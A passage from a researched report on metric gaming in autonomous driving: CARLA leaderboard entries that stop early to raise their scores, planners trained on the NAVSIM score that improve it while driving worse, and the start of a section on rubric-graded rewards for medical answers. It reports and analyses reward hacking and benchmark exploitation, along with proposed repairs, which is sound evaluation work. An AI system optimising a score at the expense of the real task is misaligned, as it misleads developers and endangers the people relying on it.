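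The NTSB discusses a related weakness in California's rules, which require companies to report how often their self-driving systems disengage. Critics argue that a developer could report fewer disengagements by keeping the system in control in riskier situations. A more cautious developer, whose system hands over control whenever a safeguard fails, could report more disengagements and look worse.

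### What changed afterward

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a separate safety department, independent of the development and testing teams.

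The software changes addressed each failure in the timeline. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and treated jaywalking as a possible goal. Uber removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. It also changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. These changes let Volvo's emergency braking stay on, which shows that the technical conflict had been solvable. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, notes that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes even before the crash.

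Uber reported that removing the delay caused no increase in false alarms. This suggests that better software can miss fewer hazards without braking unnecessarily more often. But it doesn't prove that the delay had been useless, because the cars were by then driving at 25 mph instead of 45, on one short loop, with software that had changed in many other ways.

Uber also ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is strong evidence that the changes fixed this failure, but it isn't a held-out measure of safety because Uber made several of the changes in response to the same crash.

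Regulators changed less. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one, but the permit process remained voluntary. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements, and other companies could still test there just as Uber had.

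The Board recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before the state grants a permit. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to make safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. By then, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

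## The CARLA driving score and stopping early

The evidence of metric gaming is clearer for the CARLA Autonomous Driving Leaderboard than for Uber's test cars, because teams that raised their scores without driving better published how they did it. The leaderboard is an open competition for driving software in CARLA, the simulator in which Schreier and colleagues compared detectors. Its main metric is a combined score for the whole car, whether the car runs on one end-to-end network or separate modules. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* describes an entry with five modules that won one track of the 2023 challenge.

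### How the score works

Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, describes the first version of the leaderboard, which opened in 2020. Cars drove secret routes of one to two kilometers with six kinds of traffic scenario, and by 2023 the best scores had risen from under 10 to nearly 80 out of 100. Driving very slowly helped, and Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, note that most models did so because the rules didn't penalize it, and that it made other traffic much easier to handle.

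Leaderboard 2.0 added a minimum speed, increased the number of scenarios to 38 and lengthened the routes to about ten kilometers. The best scores fell to single digits.

The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a factor from CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*:

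| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Staying stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |
| Driving too slowly for the surrounding traffic | 0.70 to 1 |

A car that finishes its route after hitting two vehicles and running one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 25.2. Distance driven off the road does not count toward route completion. The final result is the average score over all routes, so it does not equal the average completion times the average penalty.

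### Why stopping pays

Suppose a car commits infractions at a steady rate, so that each kilometer multiplies its penalty by a factor I. On a route of L kilometers, a car that completes a fraction x of the route has driven xL kilometers, and its expected score is about

100·x·I^(xL)

The first part, 100·x, grows in proportion to distance, while I^(xL) shrinks exponentially. The derivative of the logarithm of the score is 1/x + L·ln I, which is zero at

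x = −1/(L·ln I)

Before that point, driving on raises the expected score, and after it, driving on lowers it.

Zimmerlin's team's car had I = 0.43, and the test routes averaged 10.295 kilometers. With these values, the expected score peaks at about 4.2 when the car stops at x = 0.115, or about 1.2 kilometers. Driving the whole route would give about 0.02.

Each collision removes a fixed share of the credit the car has earned so far. A crash with another vehicle removes 40%, which is a loss of 0.4 kilometers' worth of credit after one kilometer and 3.2 kilometers' worth after eight. Each additional kilometer adds the same credit before penalties, so the car risks losing more the farther it drives.

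The best stopping distance, −1/ln I kilometers, doesn't depend on the length of the route. On a 1.5-kilometer route, the same car should still stop after 1.2 kilometers, but this would raise its expected score only from 28.2 to 29.1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* already used the same factors for collisions, red lights and stop signs, but the formula did little harm until the routes became longer. On the new routes, stopping early raises the expected score of any car with I below 0.907, which corresponds to about two vehicle collisions per route.

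Other rules also limit how much a car's score falls when it stops. If a car does nothing for 180 seconds, the simulator ends the route without applying a penalty factor. The penalty for driving too slowly applies each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that stops after a tenth of the route never reaches the first check.

Both parts of the score are sensible, since a car that gets farther is more useful and a car that hits people should lose credit. The incentive to stop early comes entirely from the rule for combining them, whereas in the emergency monitor each component score left out a harm that mattered. Weighted sums let a good result on one part make up for a bad result on another, and multiplying the parts, as the NAVSIM score for driving planners also does, is a common way to limit this. It had that effect in Leaderboard 2.0, where extra distance could not make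 up for repeated crashes, so a car that crashed often scored better by stopping early.

### Stopping in practice

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry in the 2024 challenge that used this calculation. The car ran on TransFuser++, an end-to-end network that learned to drive by imitating a rule-based program. The team had it stop after 1.5 kilometers instead of 1.2, because early results suggested the secret test routes contained fewer scenarios than the public validation routes. When the speed sensor showed the car had gone far enough, the software set the target speed to zero and waited for the simulator to end the route.

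They also measured the effect on the 20 validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometers:

| Training data | Stops early? | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Validation town left out | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Validation town left out | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the score by 5.3 in the first pair and by 3.5 in the second, although the network was the same. Each validation route has around 100 scenarios, so a car that stops after a tenth of the route faces only about ten of them. Zimmerlin and colleagues write that the gain "does not reflect any actual improvement in driving behavior".

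The cars that kept going scored higher than the formula predicts, probably because real infractions are unevenly spread and a few routes with unusually few of them raise the average.

The team came first on the track that lets cars use a detailed map, scoring 5.56, and second on the track that allows only sensors, scoring 5.18. CarLLaVA, a camera-only model developed at Wayve, won the sensor track. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *CarLLaVA* that the model beat the best competing entry by 32.6%.

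CarLLaVA stopped early too. In *SimLingo*, Renz and colleagues explain that the car waited until its steering was nearly straight, so that it wouldn't stop in the middle of an intersection. They tried several stopping distances on the official test server:

| Stopping distance | Official driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

Moving the stop from 1,800 to 2,100 meters added 2.38 points. A real improvement in how the model plans its path, which eliminated collisions with fixed objects, had added only 1.28.

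Some of the difference between stopping distances was luck. Three submissions of the same model with a 2,100-meter limit scored 6.9, 5.5 and 5.3. Using their average of 5.9 instead of the best result shrinks the lead over TransFuser++ from 33% to 14%. The two models scored almost the same on Bench2Drive (85.94 for the winner and 84.21 for TransFuser++), which has 220 routes of about 150 meters each and gives no advantage for stopping early. Because those routes are short and in towns the models had seen in training, the scores can't show which model is better on long routes, but they give no sign of a gap as large as the official one.

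None of the good entries completed more than 18.1% of the route, so Zimmerlin and colleagues inferred that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". Low completion is weak evidence by itself, since a car may simply get stuck. A leading model from Leaderboard 1.0, entered without retraining, completed 8.5% and scored 0.58. But the CARLA team, which organizes the leaderboard, reached a similar conclusion about participants in general. It wrote in its announcement of Leaderboard 2.1 that participants had learned over time that attempting the full route was not the best way to score well, and that their aim had become "to find out the best possible moment to stop".

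### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues disclosed the flaw and proposed a repair, the normalized driving score. It divides the number of each kind of infraction by the kilometers driven before using it as an exponent. The penalty is then the factor I itself, not I multiplied by itself for every kilometer, and the score is about

100·x·I

If the car drives equally well throughout, I stays the same and the score rises in a straight line until the end of the route. In Zimmerlin's test on the validation routes, stopping early raised the original score from 0.70 to 4.81 but lowered the normalized score from 5.02 to 0.98. The test used harsher penalty factors, such as 0.1 for hitting a pedestrian, to keep the scores in a similar range.

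The drawback of the repair is that a serious infraction counts for less on a long drive. With the original factors, hitting one pedestrian in ten kilometers lowers the normalized score by only 7%, but halves the official score.

The organizers chose a different formula for Leaderboard 2.1, which took effect in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the penalty as

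P = 1/(1 + Σ cⱼ·nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The first infraction costs about as much as before. One vehicle collision gives a penalty of 0.59, compared with 0.60 under the old rule. Later infractions cost far less, so ten vehicle collisions give 0.125 instead of 0.006.

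The next table applies all three formulas to a car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometer and commits no other infractions, which gives I = 0.43. It uses the original factors for the normalized score.

| Distance driven | Leaderboard 2.0 | Normalized score | Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 km | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 km | 3.6 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 km | 0.7 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
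| 10.3 km (whole route) | 0.02 | 43.0 | 7.7 |

Under the 2.1 formula, the expected score rises until the end of the route, so no stopping distance chosen in advance beats finishing. But the increase slows, and the second half of the route adds only about half a point.

In theory, this car could still raise its score by stopping at two kilometers on routes where it had not yet had a collision. That would happen on about 4% of routes, and its score at that point would be 19.4. If it drove on, it could expect about 14 collisions and a final score of about 10. A team could exploit this only if the car could detect its own collisions, which its motion sensors would probably allow.

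### How researchers have reported scores since

CARLA advises against comparing infraction scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1. Researchers now use several formulas, sometimes on the same routes. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, used the validation routes because the official test server was inactive. They applied the 2.1 formula and did not stop the cars early. Adding a module that estimates collision risk raised TransFuser++'s score from 4.44 to 5.07. The car also completed 41.9% of the route instead of 39.3% and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometer.

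*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) used the normalized score for the long validation routes and the official driving score for shorter ones. Its planner, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, had a normalized score of 28.6, compared with 61.55 for the rule-based program it learned from.

As a result, TransFuser++ has at least three published scores on the validation routes, all from versions trained without the validation town. It has 3.73 under the 2.0 formula with early stopping, 2.12 under the normalized score and 4.44 under the 2.1 formula. These differences don't show whether the driving improved.

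*Safety2Drive* (2025) adopted the 2.1 penalty, but *LACO* (2026) and *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still use the old formula, which multiplies the score by a penalty factor for every infraction. The old formula makes little difference on short routes, but on long ones it again rewards stopping early.

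*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) examines route completion and the infraction penalty separately, as well as the combined score, to determine whether a planner did badly because it made too little progress or broke rules. The same breakdown exposes early stopping, as when the driving score rises from 0.96 to 5.10 but route completion falls from 68.5% to 11.5%.

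## Driving planners trained on the NAVSIM score

In the 2024 CARLA challenge, teams calculated when their cars should stop to raise their scores. If developers use a driving score as the training reward, the training algorithm can find similar gains without anyone calculating them. Many developers now use the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests driving planners on recordings of real traffic, as the reward.

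### Planners that did not need cameras

NAVSIM's designers wanted to replace an older test that a planner could pass without any view of the road. Researchers used to score planners on the nuScenes dataset mainly by L2 error, the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or laser data. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners with full sensor data.

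Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also removed the past path from the input, because a human driver had produced it. Their network received only the car's "ego status" (its speed, acceleration and turning angle) and a driving command such as "turn left". Its average error was 0.35 meters, compared with 0.46 for the best version of UniAD, a large end-to-end model. The two had the same collision rate.

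The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is nearly always right. Even planners with cameras relied on this shortcut. When Li and colleagues fed blank images to a planner called VAD, its object detection failed completely, but its plans hardly changed. The models did differ on a new measure, the share of planned paths that hit the edge of the road, which was 2.93% for the ego-status network and 1.59% for UniAD.

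### How the NAVSIM score works

In *NAVSIM*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) dealt with the shortcut by removing easy scenes, including every scene in which a car could score above 0.8 out of 1 by keeping its speed and direction. On the remaining test scenes, a network given only ego status scores 0.656, while all the planners they tested with sensors score above 0.83.

They also replaced L2 error. The planner receives real sensor data once and plans the next four seconds. A standard tracking controller then steers a simple model of the car along the plan, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. From the result, the software computes the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

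PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Part | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC (gate) | No at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (gate) | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress, relative to a rule-based planner with perfect information | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | Time to collision stays above a threshold | 0 or 1 |
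| C | Acceleration and jerk stay within limits | 0 or 1 |

A plan scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92 if it passes every check and makes 80% of the possible progress. A plan that hits a pedestrian scores zero. The terms inside the brackets can still offset one another, and failing the comfort check lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. The score also penalizes caution only lightly, so a car that stays still can earn 7/12, or 0.58, as long as nothing goes wrong around it.

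A simulator computes the score, but the planner never has to respond to the results of its own driving. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test with simulation-based metrics. Dauner and colleagues themselves warned that a high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving, and encouraged developers to test in simulators such as CARLA as well.

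### From test to training target

*DriveFuture* (2026) explains that the NAVSIM scoring formula began as a way to choose trajectories. The Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner, generates several candidate paths, scores each one and follows the highest-scoring one. NAVSIM's designers adopted its scoring rule as their metric.

Learned planners soon used the rule in the same way. Hydra-MDP, which won the first NAVSIM challenge in 2024 from a field of 143 teams, learned to predict the sub-scores of many sampled paths and combined the predictions with a measure of how closely each path resembled human driving. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent planner that generates 64 candidate paths per scene, predicts their sub-scores, combines them with the PDMS formula and picks the path with the highest result. During training, the real scoring software computes the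 sub-scores that the planner learns to predict.

Others use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses it both to build the reward and to evaluate the result. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) bases its reward weights on the importance of each part of PDMS and gives a weight of only 0.1 to imitating the human driver.

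CLOVER scores 0.945, almost the same as the 0.948 for the recorded human drivers. Ang and colleagues caution that maximizing a learned score directly can exploit its prediction errors, and they limit how far each round of training can move the planner. Even a perfect prediction of PDMS would still contain any gaps in PDMS itself. Developers test on scenes that they kept out of training, which prevents a planner from succeeding by memorizing scenes. But they use the same formula in training and testing, so a planner that has learned to exploit it will score well on new scenes too.

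### Three blind spots

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined whether a higher PDMS still means better driving after planners have trained on it. They divide scoring into four steps:

score = G(h(m(T(u))))

Here u is the path the planner requests, and T is its execution by the controller. The software then measures the motion (m), converts the measurements to sub-scores (h) and aggregates them (G). A difference in driving can disappear at any of these steps. For example, if a plan brakes in jerks, the controller may smooth out some of them, the software measures the rest, the comfort check turns them into a pass or a fail, and the formula gives that result a weight of 2 out of 12.

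NAVSIM's software checks whether a car drives against traffic, but the result has zero weight in PDMS. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways by up to 3.5 meters, without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted plans in which both passed the gates, made nearly equal progress and had identical results for time to collision and comfort. The shifted plans drove an average of 8.80 meters the wrong way, but the mean difference in PDMS was 0.00002. If direction had been a gate, the shifted plans would have scored 0.80 lower on average.

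Thresholds hide differences even in behavior that the formula scores. In 291,504 evaluations of a planner on a scene, the comfort check failed 410 times, or 0.14%. The comfort term therefore adds the same 2/12 to nearly every plan that passes the gates. One of the comfort check's six parts, the limit on sideways acceleration, can't fail because the simple car model always sets that acceleration to zero.

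As a result, many different plans tie for the top score, a problem that *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) also notes. Zhu and colleagues looked at a planner called DiffusionDrive v2, which generates 800 candidates per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates shared the highest PDMS, with about 147 in an average tie. The tied plans differed greatly in heading jitter, which measures how unsteadily a plan turns:

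jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|

where θᵢ is the direction of the i-th half-second segment. A steady curve with headings of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees has zero jitter, while a wobble of 0, 10, 0 and 10 degrees has 40 degrees, or 0.70 radians. Among the tied plans, jitter ranged from about 0.4 to 7.3 radians.

The controller can also remove differences between plans before the software measures them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by averaging each point in DiffusionDrive v2's plans with its neighbors, which removed at least 70% of the jitter but changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wobbling plan scored 0.979, while the human driver's path scored 0.878. A similar adjustment to the timing of plans from another model, Qwen-Drive, cut the sharpest change in planned speed from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² but lowered PDMS by only 0.0002.

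This third blind spot is the least clearly a flaw. If the real car has an equally good controller, its passengers will not feel the plan's roughness, and Zhu and colleagues agree that successful tracking is not in itself a failure of the benchmark. The blind spot becomes a problem if someone reads the score as a measure of the planner alone or later replaces the controller.

### Before and after training on the score

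These tests show what PDMS cannot detect, but not whether training makes the undetected behavior worse. To find out, Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, the planners had learned only by imitating human drivers. ReCogDrive and NoRD were then trained on PDMS, and Qwen-Drive on a version with slightly different weights and a reward for staying near the human driver's path.

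| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B | Qwen-Drive | NoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
| Heading jitter, radians (lower is better) | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| Largest gap between plan and driven path, meters (lower is better) | 0.575 → 0.893 | 0.609 → 0.564 | 0.743 → 0.745 |

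ReCogDrive-2B's results look most like metric gaming. Its PDMS rose, but it got worse on all four of the other measures. Its jitter more than tripled, and its mean peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². After the controller processed the plans, the peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², so the scoring software received a much smaller increase. Its result for driving direction worsened by only about one percentage point, and the reduction in road departures may well outweigh that.

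Qwen-Drive's lane keeping and jitter got slightly worse, but its plans became easier for the controller to follow. The change in direction was too small to distinguish from chance.

NoRD is the counterexample, improving on every measure in the table except the last, which did not clearly change. This may be because NoRD can choose only from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, so training can't teach it to produce a wobbling one. NoRD also started from a much lower score, which left more room for ordinary improvement. Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

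NoRD's progress sub-score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slightly slower and shorter. The sub-score rose because a plan that fails a gate gets no credit for progress, and the share of plans that passed the gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the plans that passed, progress barely changed. The increase therefore reflects a real improvement in safety rather than in progress.

Selecting plans by score can exploit the same gap without training. TOAD leaves the planner's weights unchanged and searches for paths with a higher predicted PDMS. On the difficult scenes, one round of search raised the top-rated path's actual PDMS by 0.008 but lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's final path scored better on direction because the search also penalizes discomfort and straying from the original plan.

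### Gains that became losses

A planner in a real car has to keep replanning, each time starting from wherever its last plan took the car. Zhu and colleagues tested planners this way in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 four-second scenes, and each planner made a new plan every half second.

Every scene was run with two execution methods, tracking and playback. With tracking, a controller steers a simple car model along the plan, as in NAVSIM. With playback, the simulator places the car exactly at the planned position and takes its new speed from the plan. WorldEngine's released software uses playback. Everything else stayed the same, including the first plan in each scene.

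| Planner | Tracking: PDMS before → after | Gain | Playback: PDMS before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |

For three of the four planners, reinforcement learning improved results under tracking and worsened them under playback. Training cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 under tracking, but raised it from 26 to 111 under playback. NoRD and TOAD improved under both methods.

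The damage seems to come from repeated planning. When the simulator carried out only Qwen-Drive's first plan, without replanning, switching from tracking to playback changed its score by just 0.005. In an earlier playback test, 83% of the trained model's plans included slowing down between the first half second and the end of the first second. But the next plan, made half a second later, set a speed for that same moment that was 2.2 m/s higher on average. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven of these revisions raised the speed, compared with one scene for the version trained only to imitate people. In one case, the car approached a junction at 11 mph, sped up to 38 mph within four seconds and left the road, although its plans repeatedly included slowing down.

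The same upward revisions occurred with tracking, but they averaged only 0.6 m/s. One possible explanation, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that playback passes every sudden change in planned speed straight into the next plan, while a controller smooths it out first. They did not isolate the cause.

The reversal shows that the gain depends on both the planner and the controller. As with the object detectors whose scores depended on the planner, a team that replaces one module can't assume that the other's improvement will remain. The reversal doesn't prove that the trained planners would drive worse on a road. A real car can't jump to the planned position, so tracking is closer to how it moves, and the trained planners did better with tracking. ReCogDrive-2B's direction score even rose with tracking, from 0.93 to 0.99.

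The scenes also came from a list of cases where another planner had failed. Other vehicles did not react to the car, but earlier playback runs with reactive traffic gave similar results, with Qwen-Drive losing 0.358 and NoRD gaining 0.116.

A longer test gave a more favorable result. Plan-R1, a planner trained on a similar score, drove 15-second scenarios in the nuPlan simulator with a tracking controller. Reinforcement learning raised its closed-loop score from 0.855 to 0.889 with non-reactive traffic, and from 0.810 to 0.877 when other traffic reacted. Its motion became slightly less smooth, with little effect on the comfort check, but its average peak forward jerk was still far below the limit of about 4.1 m/s³, at 0.90 m/s³ with non-reactive traffic.

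### Eight planners on two benchmarks

A few months earlier, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, had found strong support for PDMS. They collected published results for planners that had been through both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA test with short routes. Eight had complete results on both:

| Planner | PDMS | Progress sub-score | Bench2Drive driving score |
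|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 0.935 | 0.913 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 0.920 | 0.886 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 0.916 | 0.843 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 0.893 | 0.823 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.886 | 0.818 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 0.883 | 0.819 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.865 | 0.787 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 0.834 | 0.788 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score was 0.90, where 1 means both tests ranked the planners in the same order. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. The collision gate had a correlation of only 0.45, probably because nearly all the planners passed it about 98% of the time. In a similar comparison of seven planners, L2 error, the older measure, had no clear relationship with closed-loop driving.

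SafeDrive is the main exception. It ranks third by PDMS but fifth by driving score, even though it does best of the eight on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues think it drives too cautiously. NAVSIM has no direct penalty for slow driving, but in a closed-loop test an overly cautious car can miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

The paper's data do not support this explanation very well. SafeDrive also ranks third on progress, ahead of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. The explanation relies on penalties for slow driving, but the paper says the version of Bench2Drive behind these scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive may still hesitate in ways that four-second plans don't reveal. Chance may also have contributed, since the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points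 between runs, and most of these scores come from a single run.

The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only eight planners. Its 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation, runs from about 0.55 to 0.98. Leaving out SafeDrive would raise the estimate to 0.96.

Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark, has faults too. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that its default controller often replaces a model's steering with steering toward the next point on the route. When they prevented this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A car that ignored its sensors, kept a constant speed and steered toward the route scored 48.6. Bench2Drive's separate comfort score was also flawed, since it mostly measured how long a car stood still. Correcting UniAD's score would not change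 the ranking of the eight planners, because UniAD is already last, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not rerun the other seven.

Both sets of findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared planners with different designs, whose PDMS differed by as much as 0.10. With gaps that wide, most reasonable scores tend to give the same ranking, as they do for object detectors of very different quality. Zhu and colleagues compared each planner before and after training on the score, which raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive by only 0.03 to 0.04. Small PDMS differences were a poor guide to Bench2Drive results even in the first study, where Hydra-NeXt beat WoTE by 0.003 on PDMS and by 12 points on Bench2Drive.

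Bench2Drive uses a controller to follow each plan, so it resembles the tracking test more than playback. All the trained planners kept their gains in the tracking test. Across the studies, then, a higher PDMS usually goes with better closed-loop driving when a suitable controller carries out the plans. The correlation may not hold with a different controller.

### What the extended score fixed

NAVSIM's second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, came out before both studies. Its Extended PDM Score (EPDMS) adds driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC) as gates, and lane keeping (LK) and two new comfort checks (HC and EC) to the average:

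EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

History comfort (HC) applies the comfort limits to the car's recorded past and simulated future together, so an abrupt change at the start of a plan counts as a violation. Extended comfort (EC) compares the motion from two successive plans and fails the planner if they differ too much. The software ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, for example by crossing the center line to pass a parked truck.

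The full test has a second stage, which checks how well a planner recovers from small deviations. Before any planner takes the test, the designers generate images from several places where a car might be four seconds later. The planner makes a new plan from each, and the places closest to where its first plan ended count most. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weights in the released software as proportional to

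exp(−d² / 0.2)

where d is the distance in meters. A starting point half a meter away therefore counts 29% as much as an exact match, and one a full meter away counts less than 1%. The software multiplies the first score by the weighted average of the second ones, so a planner that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.48.

In a comparison of 83 planners, the second stage raised the correlation with closed-loop scores from 0.83 to 0.89. That comparison left out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended comfort terms, which nuPlan's closed-loop test doesn't support, so it is evidence for the second stage but not for those terms.

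The new version does catch some of the gains that PDMS had overstated. Zhu and colleagues scored the same planners in three ways on 450 difficult scenes. The middle column applies most of the new formula to the original plans, and the last one uses the full two-stage test:

| Planner | Gain in PDMS | Gain in EPDMS, original plans | Gain in EPDMS, full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.105 | +0.077 | −0.008 |
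| Qwen-Drive | +0.063 | +0.062 | +0.003 |
| NoRD | +0.152 | +0.145 | +0.079 |

In the full test, the gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive are indistinguishable from zero, while NoRD keeps about half of its gain. Much of the difference comes from the extended comfort check. Reinforcement learning cut ReCogDrive-2B's pass rate on this check from 76% to 33% in the first stage, and Qwen-Drive's from 81% to 34%, while NoRD's rose slightly. These drops are consistent with the repeated speed changes in the playback test. Rendered images may explain some of the difference, since the full test also uses them for the original scenes.

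Adding direction to the target also helped. When TOAD searched for paths with a high predicted EPDMS, its direction score rose slightly instead of falling. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because the EPDMS version of TOAD also used a different model and different weights.

EPDMS still has the other two blind spots, because it scores comfort as pass or fail and measures motion only after the controller has smoothed it. Several of DiffusionDrive v2's candidates still tied for the top score in 269 of the 450 difficult scenes, only five fewer scenes than with PDMS. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption for human violations adds another risk, because human drivers also make dangerous mistakes.

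A planner can also still make up for poor extended comfort with its other subscores, because extended comfort has a weight of only 2 out of 16. On the official leaderboard in March 2026, the planner SimScale ranked third of the 11 listed, with an EPDMS of 0.532, although it passed the extended comfort check only 28% of the time in the first stage. The network given only ego status passed it 78% of the time but scored 0.141 overall.

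Developers now target EPDMS too. CLOVER has an optional step for EPDMS tests that favors paths close to those of a steadier planner, because CLOVER's predicted sub-scores do not cover extended comfort. CLOVER scores 0.904 when the first-stage formula is applied to NAVSIM's standard scenes, and 0.483 on difficult scenes. Cao and colleagues discourage developers from reporting first-stage results on the standard scenes because they leave out the second stage.

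## Medical advice trained on weighted checklists

A program can compute the NAVSIM score by measuring collisions and progress, but no program can directly measure whether medical advice is good. Developers instead have a second language model grade each answer against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, and use the result as the training reward. The parts are now criteria for a single answer rather than modules, but the aggregation problem is the same because training raises one number that combines their scores. Criteria also depend on one another, as modules do. For example, a list of warning signs helps little if the answer never tells a patient with those signs to go to a hospital.

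### A checklist as a reward

Researchers had mostly used rubrics to test models until Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned them into a training reward. Their method works as follows:

1. For each question, a strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, guided by a reference answer, and gives each one a weight.
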